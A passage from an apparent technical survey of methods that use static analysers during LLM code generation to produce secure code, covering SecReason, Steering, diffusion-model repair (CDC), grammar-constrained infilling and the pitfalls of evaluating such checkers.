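| No help | 14.4% | 10.8% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Strict prompt | 66.2% | 57.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% |
| Prompt with advice on the right CWE | 87.7% | 64.6% | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| INDICT | 79.5% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 71.8% |
| Repair after generation | 84.6% | 67.2% | 96.1% | 77.3% |
| SecReason | 88.2% | 72.8% | 98.1% | 81.4% |

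SecReason did best in every column, but its lead over repair after generation was small and statistically significant only for Qwen. Its lead over the prompt with advice was significant only for Gemma. That prompt used about as many tokens as SecReason, so a team that already knows which weakness a task risks could get much of the benefit without a checker. SecReason's main advantage over the repair methods is lower token use. It used 10% to 60% more tokens than unguided generation, while INDICT used up to 3.5 times as many.

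The rise from under 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1% is much larger than a team should expect, because the rules were fitted to these same tasks. With Semgrep's public rules, SecReason reached only 27.7% for Qwen and 23.2% for Gemma over both benchmarks, compared with 12.6% and 6.9% without help. Most of the programs that stayed insecure never triggered a warning (180 of 222 for Qwen and 212 of 239 for Gemma). The share of programs that didn't work also rose, from 7.9% to 15.4% for Qwen and from 2.7% to 13.1% for Gemma.

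The unguided rates may also be too low, because they appear to come from the same runs that Han and colleagues used to select the tasks. Selecting tasks because a run failed makes the rates lower than new runs on the same tasks would give. This doesn't affect the comparison between SecReason and the other methods.

### What the ablations can show

Han and colleagues also changed one part of SecReason at a time, using the fitted rules:

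| Variant | Secure and working, Qwen | Secure and working, Gemma | Mean tokens, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (cap of 3, draft kept) | 80.5% | 88.3% | 4,811 |
| Cap of 2 | 73.6% | 77.3% | 6,726 |
| Cap of 4 | 75.4% | 79.7% | 7,042 |
| Roll back to the last code fence boundary | 77.2% | 79.7% | 7,609 |
| No suggested repair in the warning | 60.3% | 62.4% | 7,516 |

Leaving out the suggested repair worsened results the most, by 20 to 26 percentage points. Each rule should therefore include a specific repair, since naming the flaw is often not enough.

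It is hard to see how raising the cap to 4 could have lowered Gemma's rate by almost nine points, because the higher cap makes a difference only when the same rule would interrupt a run for the fourth time, and SecReason averaged only about one repair per run. All the Gemma variants, including the one with the lower cap, also used at least 39% more tokens than the default, so something besides the settings may have differed between these runs. The rollback result is therefore weak evidence that keeping the draft is better, especially as Qwen's difference was not significant.

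In the main experiment, 120 of SecReason's 765 runs failed to deliver secure, working code. Only 10 of these were insecure, while the other 110 did not work. Of those 110, 58 failed to compile because the model called a library function that the installed version lacked, or called it with the wrong arguments. In another 31, the repaired code compiled but contained a logic error or rejected legitimate input. Writing the suggested repairs for the library versions that a project uses would probably help.

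The position of the warning may matter too. In 228 runs, a warning arrived while the model was still inside a code fence, and 72.4% of these ended in secure, working code, compared with 89.4% of the others. The entire gap came from code that didn't work. The tasks in those 228 runs may have been harder, but it is worth testing whether the checker should wait until the model closes the fence.

### Deleting the flagged code

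Lunghi and colleagues test two strategies, both of which run Semgrep after each line and delete code when it raises an alert.

In *Comment*, the prompt instructs the model to begin each block of code with a comment describing what it will do next. After an alert, the harness deletes everything back to the last such comment before the flagged line. It then adds a comment worded as the model's promise to avoid the issue, followed by Semgrep's message, and the model continues from there.

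*Steering* deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds the alert to the end of the user's message with a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that rule. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert returns in the next round, the harness deletes the whole program so that the model can also change its imports. The message holds at most two alerts, and the harness rolls back at most five times. If the alert remains after that, the model finishes the program with the analyser switched off.

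Both strategies work with hosted models, since they only need to stop a request and send a new one. Steering makes less use of prefix caching than SecReason, because changing the user's message forces the engine to reprocess all the code that follows.

The table shows the secure-and-functional rate for three models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Unguided | Comment | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
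| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.3% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 12.9% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 31.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 10.3% | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 38.9% | 38.9% | 28.6% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 31.5% | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 34.7% | 35.2% | 30.6% |
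| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 52.5% | 45.7% | 64.4% |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, both for Steering with DeepSeek. The rate rose by 11.9 points on RiskyPy and fell by 10.3 points on BaxBench. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that the judge considered safe rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%.

The best argument for these strategies is their low token use, which is 0.9 to 1.9 times that of unguided generation, including deleted code. In Steering's successful case on RiskyPy, the figure was 1.7. In the same case, FDSP, which repairs finished programs using Bandit's report, reached 66.2% with 9.8 times the tokens. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without an analyser, reached 63.5% with 18.3 times. Improving on unguided generation therefore didn't require static analysis, but static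 analysis greatly reduced the number of tokens needed.

Comment passes on only the analyser's message, while Steering adds a recommended repair. The recommended repair may be why Steering did much better than Comment with DeepSeek on RiskyPy, and this explanation would agree with SecReason's ablation. However, the two strategies also delete different amounts of code, and Comment did slightly better than Steering with both Qwen models on RiskyPy.

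### Which alerts led to a repair

For every rule that interrupted the model, Lunghi and colleagues compared the program written under Steering with the unguided one. "Solved" means that an insecure program became secure and still worked, and "broken" means that a working program stopped working. The figures for DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B combine three runs.

| Semgrep's objection | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
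|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | 30 solved, 2 broken (of 99) | 9 solved, 6 broken (of 99) | 0 solved, 2 broken (of 33) |
| `eval` | 21 solved, 0 broken (of 33) | 2 solved, 23 broken (of 63) | 0 solved, 6 broken (of 19) |
| `pickle` | 7 solved, 2 broken (of 12) | 3 solved, 6 broken (of 14) | 1 solved, 4 broken (of 6) |
| Subprocess with a shell | 4 solved, 5 broken (of 45) | 1 solved, 3 broken (of 48) | 0 solved, 5 broken (of 18) |
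| Server listens on 0.0.0.0 | 0 solved, 18 broken (of 78) | 0 solved, 13 broken (of 82) | 0 solved, 7 broken (of 27) |

In most of the remaining cases, the alert was still there or the unguided program had been secure anyway.

Replacing the XML parser is the easiest repair because the rest of the program can stay the same. Replacing a shell command is harder because the code around it may have to change too, and with all three models this alert broke more programs than it repaired. Removing `eval` from a calculator means writing a small parser, which DeepSeek managed and the Qwen models mostly did not. Model size alone doesn't explain this difference, since the larger Qwen model broke working programs about as often as the smaller one.

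The counts of broken programs are probably too low, because the classification puts a case under "did nothing" if the unguided program was already secure, even when the alert then broke it. The published rates for DeepSeek on BaxBench imply that the number of working applications fell by 45, from 166 to 121 of 252, but the table shows only 18 broken programs for the rule that caused most of this damage. A team choosing rules this way should count every working program that stops working.

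### When the alarm is false

The rule against listening on 0.0.0.0 raises false alarms on BaxBench, because the benchmark's servers must use that address. In 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the program written without guidance worked, the model removed the required address, even though the prompt told it to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Human developers tend to ignore alarms they distrust, which leaves the program intact.

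Static analyzers often raise false alarms. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), people checked 1,080 generated samples, and only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched their judgments.

Han and colleagues found much less damage. They took 15 tasks that both models had solved securely and wrote rules that were wrong on purpose. Some rules objected to code that no correct solution can do without, such as any call to `hashlib` in a hashing task. Others objected to code with an equivalent alternative, such as `malloc`, which the model can replace with `calloc`. The table shows how many of 75 runs produced a program that didn't work:

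| Model and method | No false alarm | Alarm on replaceable code | Alarm on essential code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, repair after generation | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen, SecReason | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma, repair after generation | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma, SecReason | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The differences amount to only a few runs, but the effect on token use is clear. False alarms raised the repair loop's median to between 2.8 and 4.4 times its normal level, and SecReason's to at most 1.6 times.

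Han and colleagues read 93 runs in which SecReason had given a false warning. The model rejected the warning in 45% of them, checked the suggested repair against its plan in 38%, and carried on without comment in 17%. When the same kind of warning came after the program was finished, the model accepted it 75% of the time.

The two studies may disagree partly because they deliver warnings differently. SecReason inserts its warning partway through the model's reasoning, with the draft still visible, so the model can compare the warning with the draft. Steering deletes the flagged line and places the alert in the user's message, where it looks like part of the request. The models in that study also wrote short outputs, averaging 125 to 799 tokens without guidance, which left little room to consider whether an alert was right.

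The false alarms also differed. A model can easily tell that a hashing function needs `hashlib`. The advice not to listen on every network interface is usually sensible, and the reason to ignore it here is how the tests reach the server. Breaking that connection also makes the whole application fail, while replacing `malloc` with `calloc` changes very little. Nobody has yet run both systems on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the warning's position and how much from the choice of alarms.

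Models don't act on every alert. DeepSeek kept the code in 53.4% of the cases where Semgrep flagged a web address computed at run time, which many RiskyPy tasks require. Lunghi and colleagues suggest that the model should either fix flagged code or explain why the task justifies it. That seems worth trying, but a rule that conflicts with a known deployment requirement should be switched off before generation starts.

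Even a correct message can disturb a model's reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted necessary changes to mathematics and programming tasks while models were reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. In about 80% of the errors that followed an update, the model had failed to check the new information and use it in its answer. A short note with guidance solved the problem on the easier mathematics tasks but only reduced it on the harder tasks, including programming. A security warning changes the task less than these updates did, so accuracy should fall less, but the result is another reason to warn early.

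### Models that interrupt themselves

A model can also learn to trigger its own corrections. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, trained models on about 1,000 real security fixes in C and C++ and added special tokens to their vocabulary, including one that starts a correction. The model then copies the flawed piece of code and writes a replacement, which a small program substitutes before the user sees the result. A mask ensures that the copied text occurs in the code. Without it, in about 10% of corrections, the model quoted code that didn't exist.

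With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of C programs with no static-checker findings rose from 64.4% to 73.8%, with only 6% more output tokens. Training on the corrected functions alone gave 66.5%, so the gain came mainly from learning to revise. Yang and colleagues measured security with static checkers but used different tasks to test whether code worked, so they don't show how many programs were both secure and working. About a third of the 40 revised programs they inspected had changes unrelated to security.

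This removes the need for an analyser during generation, but it also means there is no rule or line number to explain why the code changed. A team that needs such a record would still have to run an analyser on the generated code.

### One interruption, step by step

Suppose a reasoning model has to write a function that returns a user's logins. The checker works like SecReason, and the token counts here are invented. After 900 tokens of reasoning, the model opens a code fence and drafts this:

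```python
import subprocess

def logins(username):
    out = subprocess.run(f"last | grep {username}", shell=True,
                         capture_output=True, text=True)
```

1. **Stop.** The line break after the closing bracket completes the statement. A rule matches because the shell command contains a variable, and the checker halts the model at token 960.
2. **Delete.** The checker deletes nothing, since this is only a draft. It closes the code fence so that the model doesn't mistake the warning for code.
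3. **Explain.** It appends an 80-token warning about a possible command injection (CWE-78). The warning quotes the f-string, suggests a list of arguments without a shell, and asks the model to keep the functionality.
4. **Resume.** The engine has stored its results for the first 960 tokens, so it processes only the fence marker and the warning. The model notes that a list of arguments can't contain a pipe and decides to filter the output in Python.
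5. **Count.** The checker records one interruption out of three for this rule. It replays the old draft without reporting the old flaw again, then scans the new version as it arrives:

```python
import subprocess

def logins(username):
    out = subprocess.run(["last"], capture_output=True, text=True)
    return [line for line in out.stdout.splitlines() if username in line]
```

The rule no longer matches. If the model had used a shell again, the checker would have repeated the warning with a heading to indicate that the issue persisted. After the third warning, it would have let the model finish, and the result of a final scan would have determined whether to reject the program.

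Under Steering, the harness would instead have deleted the call to `subprocess.run`, added the alert to the user's message and sent a new request ending at `def logins(username):`. After a second alert of the same kind, it would have deleted the import as well.

The new draft is safe from command injection, but it handles an empty username differently. In the old version, `grep` would have stopped with an error, leaving the output empty. The new version returns every user's logins because Python finds an empty string in every line. The security rule can't detect this, so the program still needs a functional test with an empty username.

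## Checking code that is filled in out of order

The methods so far assume that the model has written everything above a certain point and nothing below it. But an editor's completion tool often works in the middle of a file, and diffusion language models don't write from start to end. In both cases the unfinished code has gaps with finished code after them, and a checker can use that later code.

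### A gap with known code on both sides

Infilling means writing the missing text between a fixed beginning and a fixed ending. Developers can train a left-to-right model to do this by cutting training files into three parts, moving the middle part to the end, and marking each part with a special token (Melcer, Fulton and colleagues, 2024, *Constrained Decoding for Fill-in-the-Middle Code Language Models*). The model then reads the code on both sides of the gap before it writes the middle.

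This reduces the number of possible completions. If a is the code before the gap and b the code after it, a completion is now a text c such that a + c + b is a whole program. Some findings that would be provisional on a alone can therefore be settled. Here is a C function with a gap on line 6:

```c
1  int starts_with_hash(const char *path) {
2      int result = 0;
3      char *buf = malloc(256);
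4      if (buf == NULL) return -1;
5      FILE *f = fopen(path, "r");
6      ▢
7      free(buf);
8      return result;
9  }
```

| Rule | Lines 1–5 alone | With lines 7–9 | What the fill can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of `buf` | provisional | no match, because line 7 frees it | A `return` in the gap would skip line 7 |
| Leak of `f` | provisional | provisional | The fill has to close the file, because lines 7–9 don't |
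| Double free of `buf` | no match | no match | The fill could free `buf` and then continue to line 7 |

Suppose the model fills the gap with this:

```c
    if (f == NULL)
        return -1;
    if (fgets(buf, 256, f))
        result = buf[0] == '#';
    fclose(f);
```

The leak of `buf` becomes final at the early `return`, which skips line 7. The leak of `f` disappears when the last line is added. Without that line, the finding about `f` would have become final when the fill ended, because the rest of the function is already known.

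To repair the first leak, the model has to call `free(buf)` before the early `return`. A checker must not report this call as a double free, since that path never reaches line 7. If the fill freed `buf` and continued to line 7, the report would be correct. A checker given only lines 1–5 would have no basis for flagging either version.

Known code can also contain a sink. If `os.system(cmd)` comes after the gap, a checker can detect that `cmd` will be passed to a shell while the model is still writing the code that builds it. However, the fill can change what the later code does. It can return early, give `cmd` a new value, or end with a `#` that comments out any known code that follows on the same line. The checker should therefore analyse the joined text rather than each part separately.

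### Quotients of a grammar

The fill and the code around it have to parse together before they can be checked. Running an ordinary parser on the joined text after every token shows whether the fill could stop at that point, but not whether a longer fill could still connect to the code after the gap.

Melcer and colleagues answer this question with quotients. If L is the set of valid programs, the right quotient by a fixed ending b contains every text that becomes valid when b follows it. The left quotient by a beginning a contains every text that can follow a:

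L / b = { w : w + b is in L }

a \ L = { w : a + w is in L }

Applying both leaves exactly the permitted fills.

For the unfinished call `foo(a,`, the parser records each construct that has begun but not ended, here an argument list inside a call inside an expression. It then works outwards. In the example's simplified grammar, the argument list needs another expression, and the call needs a closing bracket. A second pair of brackets could then follow, in case `foo` returns a function. These remaining pieces form a new grammar that describes what can come next. For the code after the gap, the method reverses both the text and the grammar and repeats the process.

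Python complicates this in two ways. The code after the gap may begin inside a string opened by the fill, so the parser has to follow several possibilities at once. The indentation after the gap also doesn't show how many blocks the fill opens. The method is designed to accept every valid program, but it also accepts some invalid ones with irregular indentation.

Melcer and colleagues cut ten gaps into each of 9,539 Python files and had a small model, SantaCoder, fill them. Without constraints, 68.5% of the resulting files were valid Python, compared with 95.0% with the quotient parser. A much simpler method, which let the model write freely and used Python's own parser to find a point where the fill could end, reached 94.6%. Most of the improvement thus came from stopping in the right place. The quotient parser is faster in large files, however, because its time per token hardly depends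 on the file's length.

Their work covers only syntax and leaves memory safety, type safety, proper input sanitisation and the exclusion of memorised credentials to future work. A grammar quotient would accept the leaking fill above because it is valid C. To reject it, the checker would also need to track which memory is allocated and which files are open on each path through the gap.

They also describe "context escape", in which a fill leaves the construct around the cursor. If the cursor is between the brackets of a call, the model may close that call and start another one. This could matter for security when the cursor is inside a block such as `if user.is_admin:`, because code that the fill places after the block would run for every user.

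### Several gaps at once

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) extends the test to any number of gaps. Its example is `int ▢() { ▢ 2; }`. A finite-state machine can describe all texts that contain these pieces in this order, with anything in between. The method intersects this set with the set of texts that the C++ grammar allows. If any text is in both, such as `int main() {return 2;}`, the gaps can still be filled.

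With three gaps per program, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B produced valid C++ syntax in 32.9% of cases without constraints and 94.6% with them. The share of working programs rose only from 11.9% to 13.5%. Part of the increase in valid syntax comes from a fallback that inserts arbitrary valid text when the model gets stuck, which rarely does what the task requires.

### One denoising step

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masks, which are placeholders for tokens it has not chosen yet. In each denoising step, it computes a probability distribution for every masked position at once. It then fills some of these positions and keeps the tokens it filled earlier.

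The steps count down from T to 1. If αₜ is the expected share of filled positions at step t, the model fills a masked position with probability

(αₜ₋₁ − αₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

With four steps and a share that rises evenly from 0 to 1, this probability is 1/4 in the first step, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. In practice, models often choose the easy positions first. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports signs of this and attributes them to positions where the model is already confident.

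The `ping` function might look like this partway through:

```python
def ping():
    host = request.args.get("host")
    if host:
        cmd = ▢ ▢ ▢ host ▢
        os.system(cmd)
```

The sink is already present, but the command is still incomplete. Filling each mask with its most probable token gives the model's current prediction of the whole program, which a checker can analyse.

Grammar constraints must account for the limited number of masks. The method of Mündler and colleagues treats each run of masks as a gap of any length. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail in C. If only one mask remains between the brackets of a `for` statement, the method still accepts the closing bracket, even though one mask can't hold the two semicolons that the statement needs.

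LAVE fills the earlier masks with samples from the model's predictions and accepts a new token if a parser can extend at least one of the results. This rules out dead ends of that kind, but it occasionally rejects a good token. In a trial on code known to be completable, ten samples were enough to confirm this in 97% to 98% of cases. On C++ tasks with the model Dream-7B, LAVE raised the share of syntactically valid programs from 76.2% to 96.0%, compared with 87.6% for the earlier method. The share of working programs rose from 25.6% to 33.5%.

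When a model fills several positions in the same step, tokens that are valid individually can combine into an invalid sequence, as *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) points out. Similarly, choices that would be safe separately can combine into a vulnerability. In `subprocess.run(▢, shell=▢)`, a string containing the visitor's host name can't inject a second command without a shell, and `shell=True` is harmless with a fixed command. A step that fills both masks independently could pair that string with `shell=True`, which would allow the injection.

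### Constrained Diffusion for Code

Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, search the best guess for vulnerabilities during denoising. Their method, Constrained Diffusion for Code (CDC), also has a separate part that uses a trained scorer to improve functional correctness. The security part works as follows at a few fixed checkpoints:

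1. **Guess.** CDC takes the most probable token at every position.
2. **Analyse.** A static analyser reports each finding as a witness, which consists of a location, a repair type and a hint about the safe alternative. The repair type is "substitution" if dangerous code is present and "insertion" if something is missing.
3. **Select tokens.** CDC maps the location to the surrounding statement and related code, up to a token limit.
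4. **Reopen.** For a substitution, it turns the selected tokens back into masks. For an insertion, it adds new masks, for example just before the dangerous call.
5. **Explain.** It writes the hint into a reserved part of the prompt.
6. **Continue.** The remaining denoising steps fill the masks as usual.

CDC keeps the code that follows a flaw when correcting it, whereas rollback in a left-to-right model discards that code. On CWEval, CDC changed a median of 12 tokens per correction, compared with 113 for a left-to-right model that rewrote its program after an analyser's report.

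In the `ping` function, CDC could reopen the call to `os.system` and the line that builds the command. But the safe version also needs `import subprocess` at the top of the file, and the selected region may not extend that far.

The analyser takes its detection rules from CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. A new layer lets these rules run on masked programs by replacing each mask with a placeholder name such as `__hole_3__`, so the parser finds a name where a token is missing. This works well for a masked variable, but a mask can also stand for a bracket or comma, so the parser still has to tolerate errors.

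The analyser builds a graph of the result's syntax, control flow and data flow. It runs a taint analysis on this graph and searches it for unsafe patterns, such as a dangerous call without a required guard. It can find these patterns even when masks interrupt the data flow. The analyser does not run until the model has filled in a minimum share of the program.

The insertion repairs address a missing check only if a rule can recognise that it is missing, so the doubt Rahman and colleagues raise about omissions applies here too.

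### What CDC achieved

Shao and colleagues tested CDC with the diffusion model Dream-Coder 7B on 108 CWEval tasks. The secure-and-functional rate rose from 12.0% to 34.3%, while a prompt asking for secure code reached only 13.9%. These are the numbers of secure and working programs, calculated from the published rates:

| Language | Tasks | Without CDC | With CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25 | 6 | 18 |
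| JavaScript | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| C++ | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| Go | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 108 | 13 | 37 |

Half of the improvement came from Python, and C barely benefited. The figures also vary between runs. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, CDC gained 35 secure and working programs instead of 24.

The share of working programs also rose, from 26.9% to 39.8%, which is surprising for a security check. The hints may help the model solve the task, since they name a suitable safe pattern. The published ablations vary the size of the reopened region and the number of inserted masks, but they don't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of reopening tokens.

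A left-to-right model of similar size, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, still did better overall. Its rate rose from 21.3% to 39.8% when it rewrote failed programs once using the analyser's feedback. But the rewriting broke 21.7% of the programs that had been secure and working, while CDC broke none.

The analyser comparison used LLMSecEval+, a set of 150 LLMSecEval prompts to which the researchers added tests for function and security:

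| Analyser used by CDC | Secure | Secure and working | Gain in secure and working | Added latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 14.7% | – | – |
| Bandit | 62.7% | 17.3% | 2.6 points | 36% |
| Semgrep | 62.7% | 17.3% | 2.6 points | 288% |
| CodeQL | 54.7% | 14.7% | 0 points | timed out |
| Partial-program analyser | 80.7% | 24.7% | 10.0 points | 6.1% |

Since the partial-program analyser reuses rules from the other three tools, its advantage probably comes largely from handling masked code and linking findings to tokens. Combining three rule sets may also help, but the comparison doesn't control for that. CodeQL never finished, so its result can't be used to judge its rules.

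The method adds about 0.6 seconds of latency (6.1%), but its seven analyser calls take only 46 milliseconds in total. Most of the delay must therefore come from other steps, such as processing the inserted masks. Semgrep added about 29 seconds per program, or roughly 4 seconds per call if it ran at the same seven checkpoints.

### What a finding on a guess means

A finding on a guess is provisional if it concerns tokens that the model has not chosen yet. In the half-finished `ping` function, the best guess for line 4 might be `"ping -c 1 " + host`, which allows command injection. At the next step, `shlex.quote(host)` may become more likely, and the finding would disappear without any intervention.

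A standard diffusion model never changes filled tokens, so a finding is final once the model has filled every token involved in the flaw and no remaining mask could hold a check or sanitiser. CDC can still repair the flaw because it turns those tokens back into masks. This remasking is necessary because, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains, the usual training objective never covers tokens that are already visible.

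The paper on CDC is unclear about which kind of finding its analyser reports. The main text describes analysing the complete guess, in which every mask has a predicted token, while the appendix describes using placeholders for positions that are still masked. With placeholders, a finding depends less on tokens that may change, but the analyser has less code to analyse. Anyone building such a checker should record, for each finding, which tokens the model had already filled.

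How long a guess lasts is also uncertain. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* cites work in which the correct answer was often identifiable halfway through denoising. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) found that models often reach a correct answer at an intermediate step and later overwrite it. These results don't show how often a vulnerability in a guess survives into the finished program. The model can also overwrite code that passed an earlier scan, so the finished program still needs to be scanned.

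Checkpoint timing is a compromise, because very early scans will report many flaws that the model would have removed itself, while a late repair has to fit into code that is mostly settled. *Denoising Time Matters* found that early changes affected the meaning of the output much more than late ones, which mostly changed the wording. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that re-masking tokens had the greatest effect in a period after the start. To avoid needless repairs, one could reopen tokens only if a finding appears at two checkpoints in a row or concerns tokens already filled, though nobody seems to have tested this.

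Shao and colleagues argue that a false positive mainly adds overhead. Their low rate of broken programs supports this, but Lunghi and colleagues saw models break working servers in response to a mistaken alert. CDC's hint also stays in the prompt until a newer one replaces it, so it can keep influencing the model after the flaw has disappeared from the guess. Deleting the hint when the next scan no longer reports the flaw would be safer.

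## Measuring whether the checks make the code safer

The simplest way to judge a checker is to run an analyser on the finished programs and count the findings. A working checker should lower that number, but a finding can also disappear for reasons unrelated to security.

A program may have no findings because it no longer works. Lunghi and colleagues ran FDSP, which repairs finished programs, with Semgrep's reports on code that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had written for RiskyPy. The share of programs with a Semgrep finding fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of the programs then had no findings and didn't work.

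The analyser may also fail to parse the program. It then reports no vulnerabilities, and a script that only counts findings records the file as clean. Lunghi and colleagues had to discard candidate repairs that didn't parse, because the repair loop would otherwise have treated them as the best.

Finally, the program may still be insecure in a way that no rule covers. Firouzi and Ghafari describe code that uses a regular expression to restrict redirects to `example.com`. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may still pass, and the browser then takes the visitor to `evil.com` because it treats the text before the `@` as a user name. The static analysers reported nothing. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) calls this kind of discrepancy the "static-pass dynamic-fail gap".

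### Scoring a checker with its own analyser

An evaluation is circular if it tests the code's security with the same analyser that guided the model. The model has already received that analyser's warnings, so a lower warning count mainly shows that the model acted on them. The CodeQL test of DeepDevVuln described earlier had this problem.

Lunghi and colleagues measured how misleading this can be. On RiskyPy, they compared unguided generation with four methods that give the model an analyser's reports: Comment, Steering, and FDSP with either Bandit or Semgrep. With three models, this makes 12 comparisons, and they scored each one in two ways:

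| Measure | Significant gains | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Works and neither analyser flags it | 12 of 12 | +12.3 to +48.4 points |
| Works and an independent judge considers it secure | 2 of 12 | −6.8 to +13.7 points |

The two confirmed gains came from FDSP with Bandit and from Steering, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. In a typical case of the discrepancy, Comment with Qwen2.5-72B raised the share of working programs without findings by 28.8 points but the secure-and-functional rate by only 0.5 points.

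The other ten results don't prove that guidance had no effect, because RiskyPy has only 73 tasks and the judge makes mistakes. But the secure-and-functional rate fell in seven of the 12 comparisons, so a lack of statistical power can't explain the whole difference. The count leaves out PromSec, which uses Bandit's findings to score its rewrites and decide when to stop, but never shows them to the model. PromSec lowered both measures with all three models.

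Scoring the programs with a second analyser doesn't make the evaluation independent. When Semgrep guided the model, Bandit also found problems less often, but the two tools have similar rules for `eval`, `pickle`, shell commands and XML parsing. An independent evaluation needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether attacks on the programs succeed.

### The ceiling set by recall

A checker can prompt a repair only if its analyser reports a problem. The analyser's recall on insecure programs therefore limits how much safer the checker can make the code, however good the model is at repairing it.

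The table shows what Semgrep and Bandit reported on working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote without guidance. The counts cover three runs and are calculated from the rates that Lunghi and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Insecure and flagged | Secure and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 215 | 9 (4.2%) | 3 (2.3%) |
| BaxBench | 166 | 68 | 22 (32.4%) | 35 (35.7%) |
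| RiskyPy | 211 | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 99 (86.1%) |

If the model had perfectly repaired every flagged program, the share of working programs that were insecure would have fallen from 62.0% to 59.4% on SecEvalPlus and from 45.5% to 2.8% on RiskyPy.

The benchmark results differ so much partly because RiskyPy's developers chose tasks that trigger these analysers, so recall is unlikely to be similar in an ordinary project. Recall on SecEvalPlus may be unusually low, since many of its weaknesses have no pattern that a rule could match.

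Precision can also mislead unless one compares it with the share of all working programs that are insecure. On BaxBench, 38.6% of the flagged applications were insecure, compared with 41.0% of all the working ones, so a flag did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. Precision was much higher on SecEvalPlus, at 75.0%, but 62.0% of all the working programs there were insecure, and the analysers flagged only 12 programs.

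An easier check is to compare the last two columns. A detector is informative only if it flags a larger share of the insecure programs than of the secure ones. On RiskyPy the difference is small, and on BaxBench the flagged share is larger for the secure programs.

### Testing rules on new tasks

A team can raise recall by writing rules for the faults its models produce. Han and colleagues fitted their rules to programs written by two of their six models, but the rules still detected 99.5% of the insecure programs written by the other four.

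This result suggests that the rules work on new code, but all six models had solved the same 173 tasks. The researchers therefore had a language model write rules from a random half of the tasks. These rules detected 97.0% of the insecure programs for that half but only 7.0% for the other half. Semgrep's public rules had detected 36.7% over the full set. The comparison is rough because Semgrep's figure covers both halves, but the rules fitted to one half were probably much worse than Semgrep's on new tasks.

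Testing on new models hid the problem because different models tend to make the same mistakes on the same task. Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote it explained 6%.

Rules should therefore be tested on tasks that weren't used to write them. A company would do better still to write the rules from some projects and test them on others, because tasks from one project often share libraries and helper functions. All settings should also be final before the test. Rahman and colleagues did this for SPLASH, their method for choosing among candidate programs and locating flaws. They made all their design choices on 70% of the tasks and left the rest unexamined. On the unseen tasks, the method's advantage over choosing a program at random was within two percentage points of its overall advantage.

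### Checking analysers against people and proofs

For the human check mentioned earlier, Firouzi and Ghafari used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote, ten for each of 108 tasks. One reviewer examined every program for the weakness its task was designed to provoke, and a second reviewer checked one program per task. They judged 61% of the programs secure.

Semgrep's classification matched the human one for only 65% of the programs. Based on its published recall and precision, it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the share it marked secure, 60%, was close to the human figure.

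| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Both agree | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL's verdict matched the human one in 61% of cases, according to the paper. A tool that never reported a vulnerability would also match in 61% of cases, because 61% of the programs were secure. But the published recall and precision imply that CodeQL matched in about 68% of cases, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Recall and precision are more useful than the agreement rate because they separate missed vulnerabilities from false alarms.

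The reviewers looked only for the target weakness, so programs they called secure may contain other weaknesses, and some of the analysers' additional findings may be correct.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used a solver instead of human reviewers. Their tool, COBALT, searches generated code for risky operations and asks the solver Z3 for an input that would cause a fault. One common example is this C line:

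```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An `int` usually takes four bytes. If the program calculates the size with 32-bit numbers and n is 2³⁰ + 1, the correct result of 2³² + 4 doesn't fit and wraps around to 4. The program then allocates four bytes for more than a billion numbers, and writing those numbers overflows the buffer.

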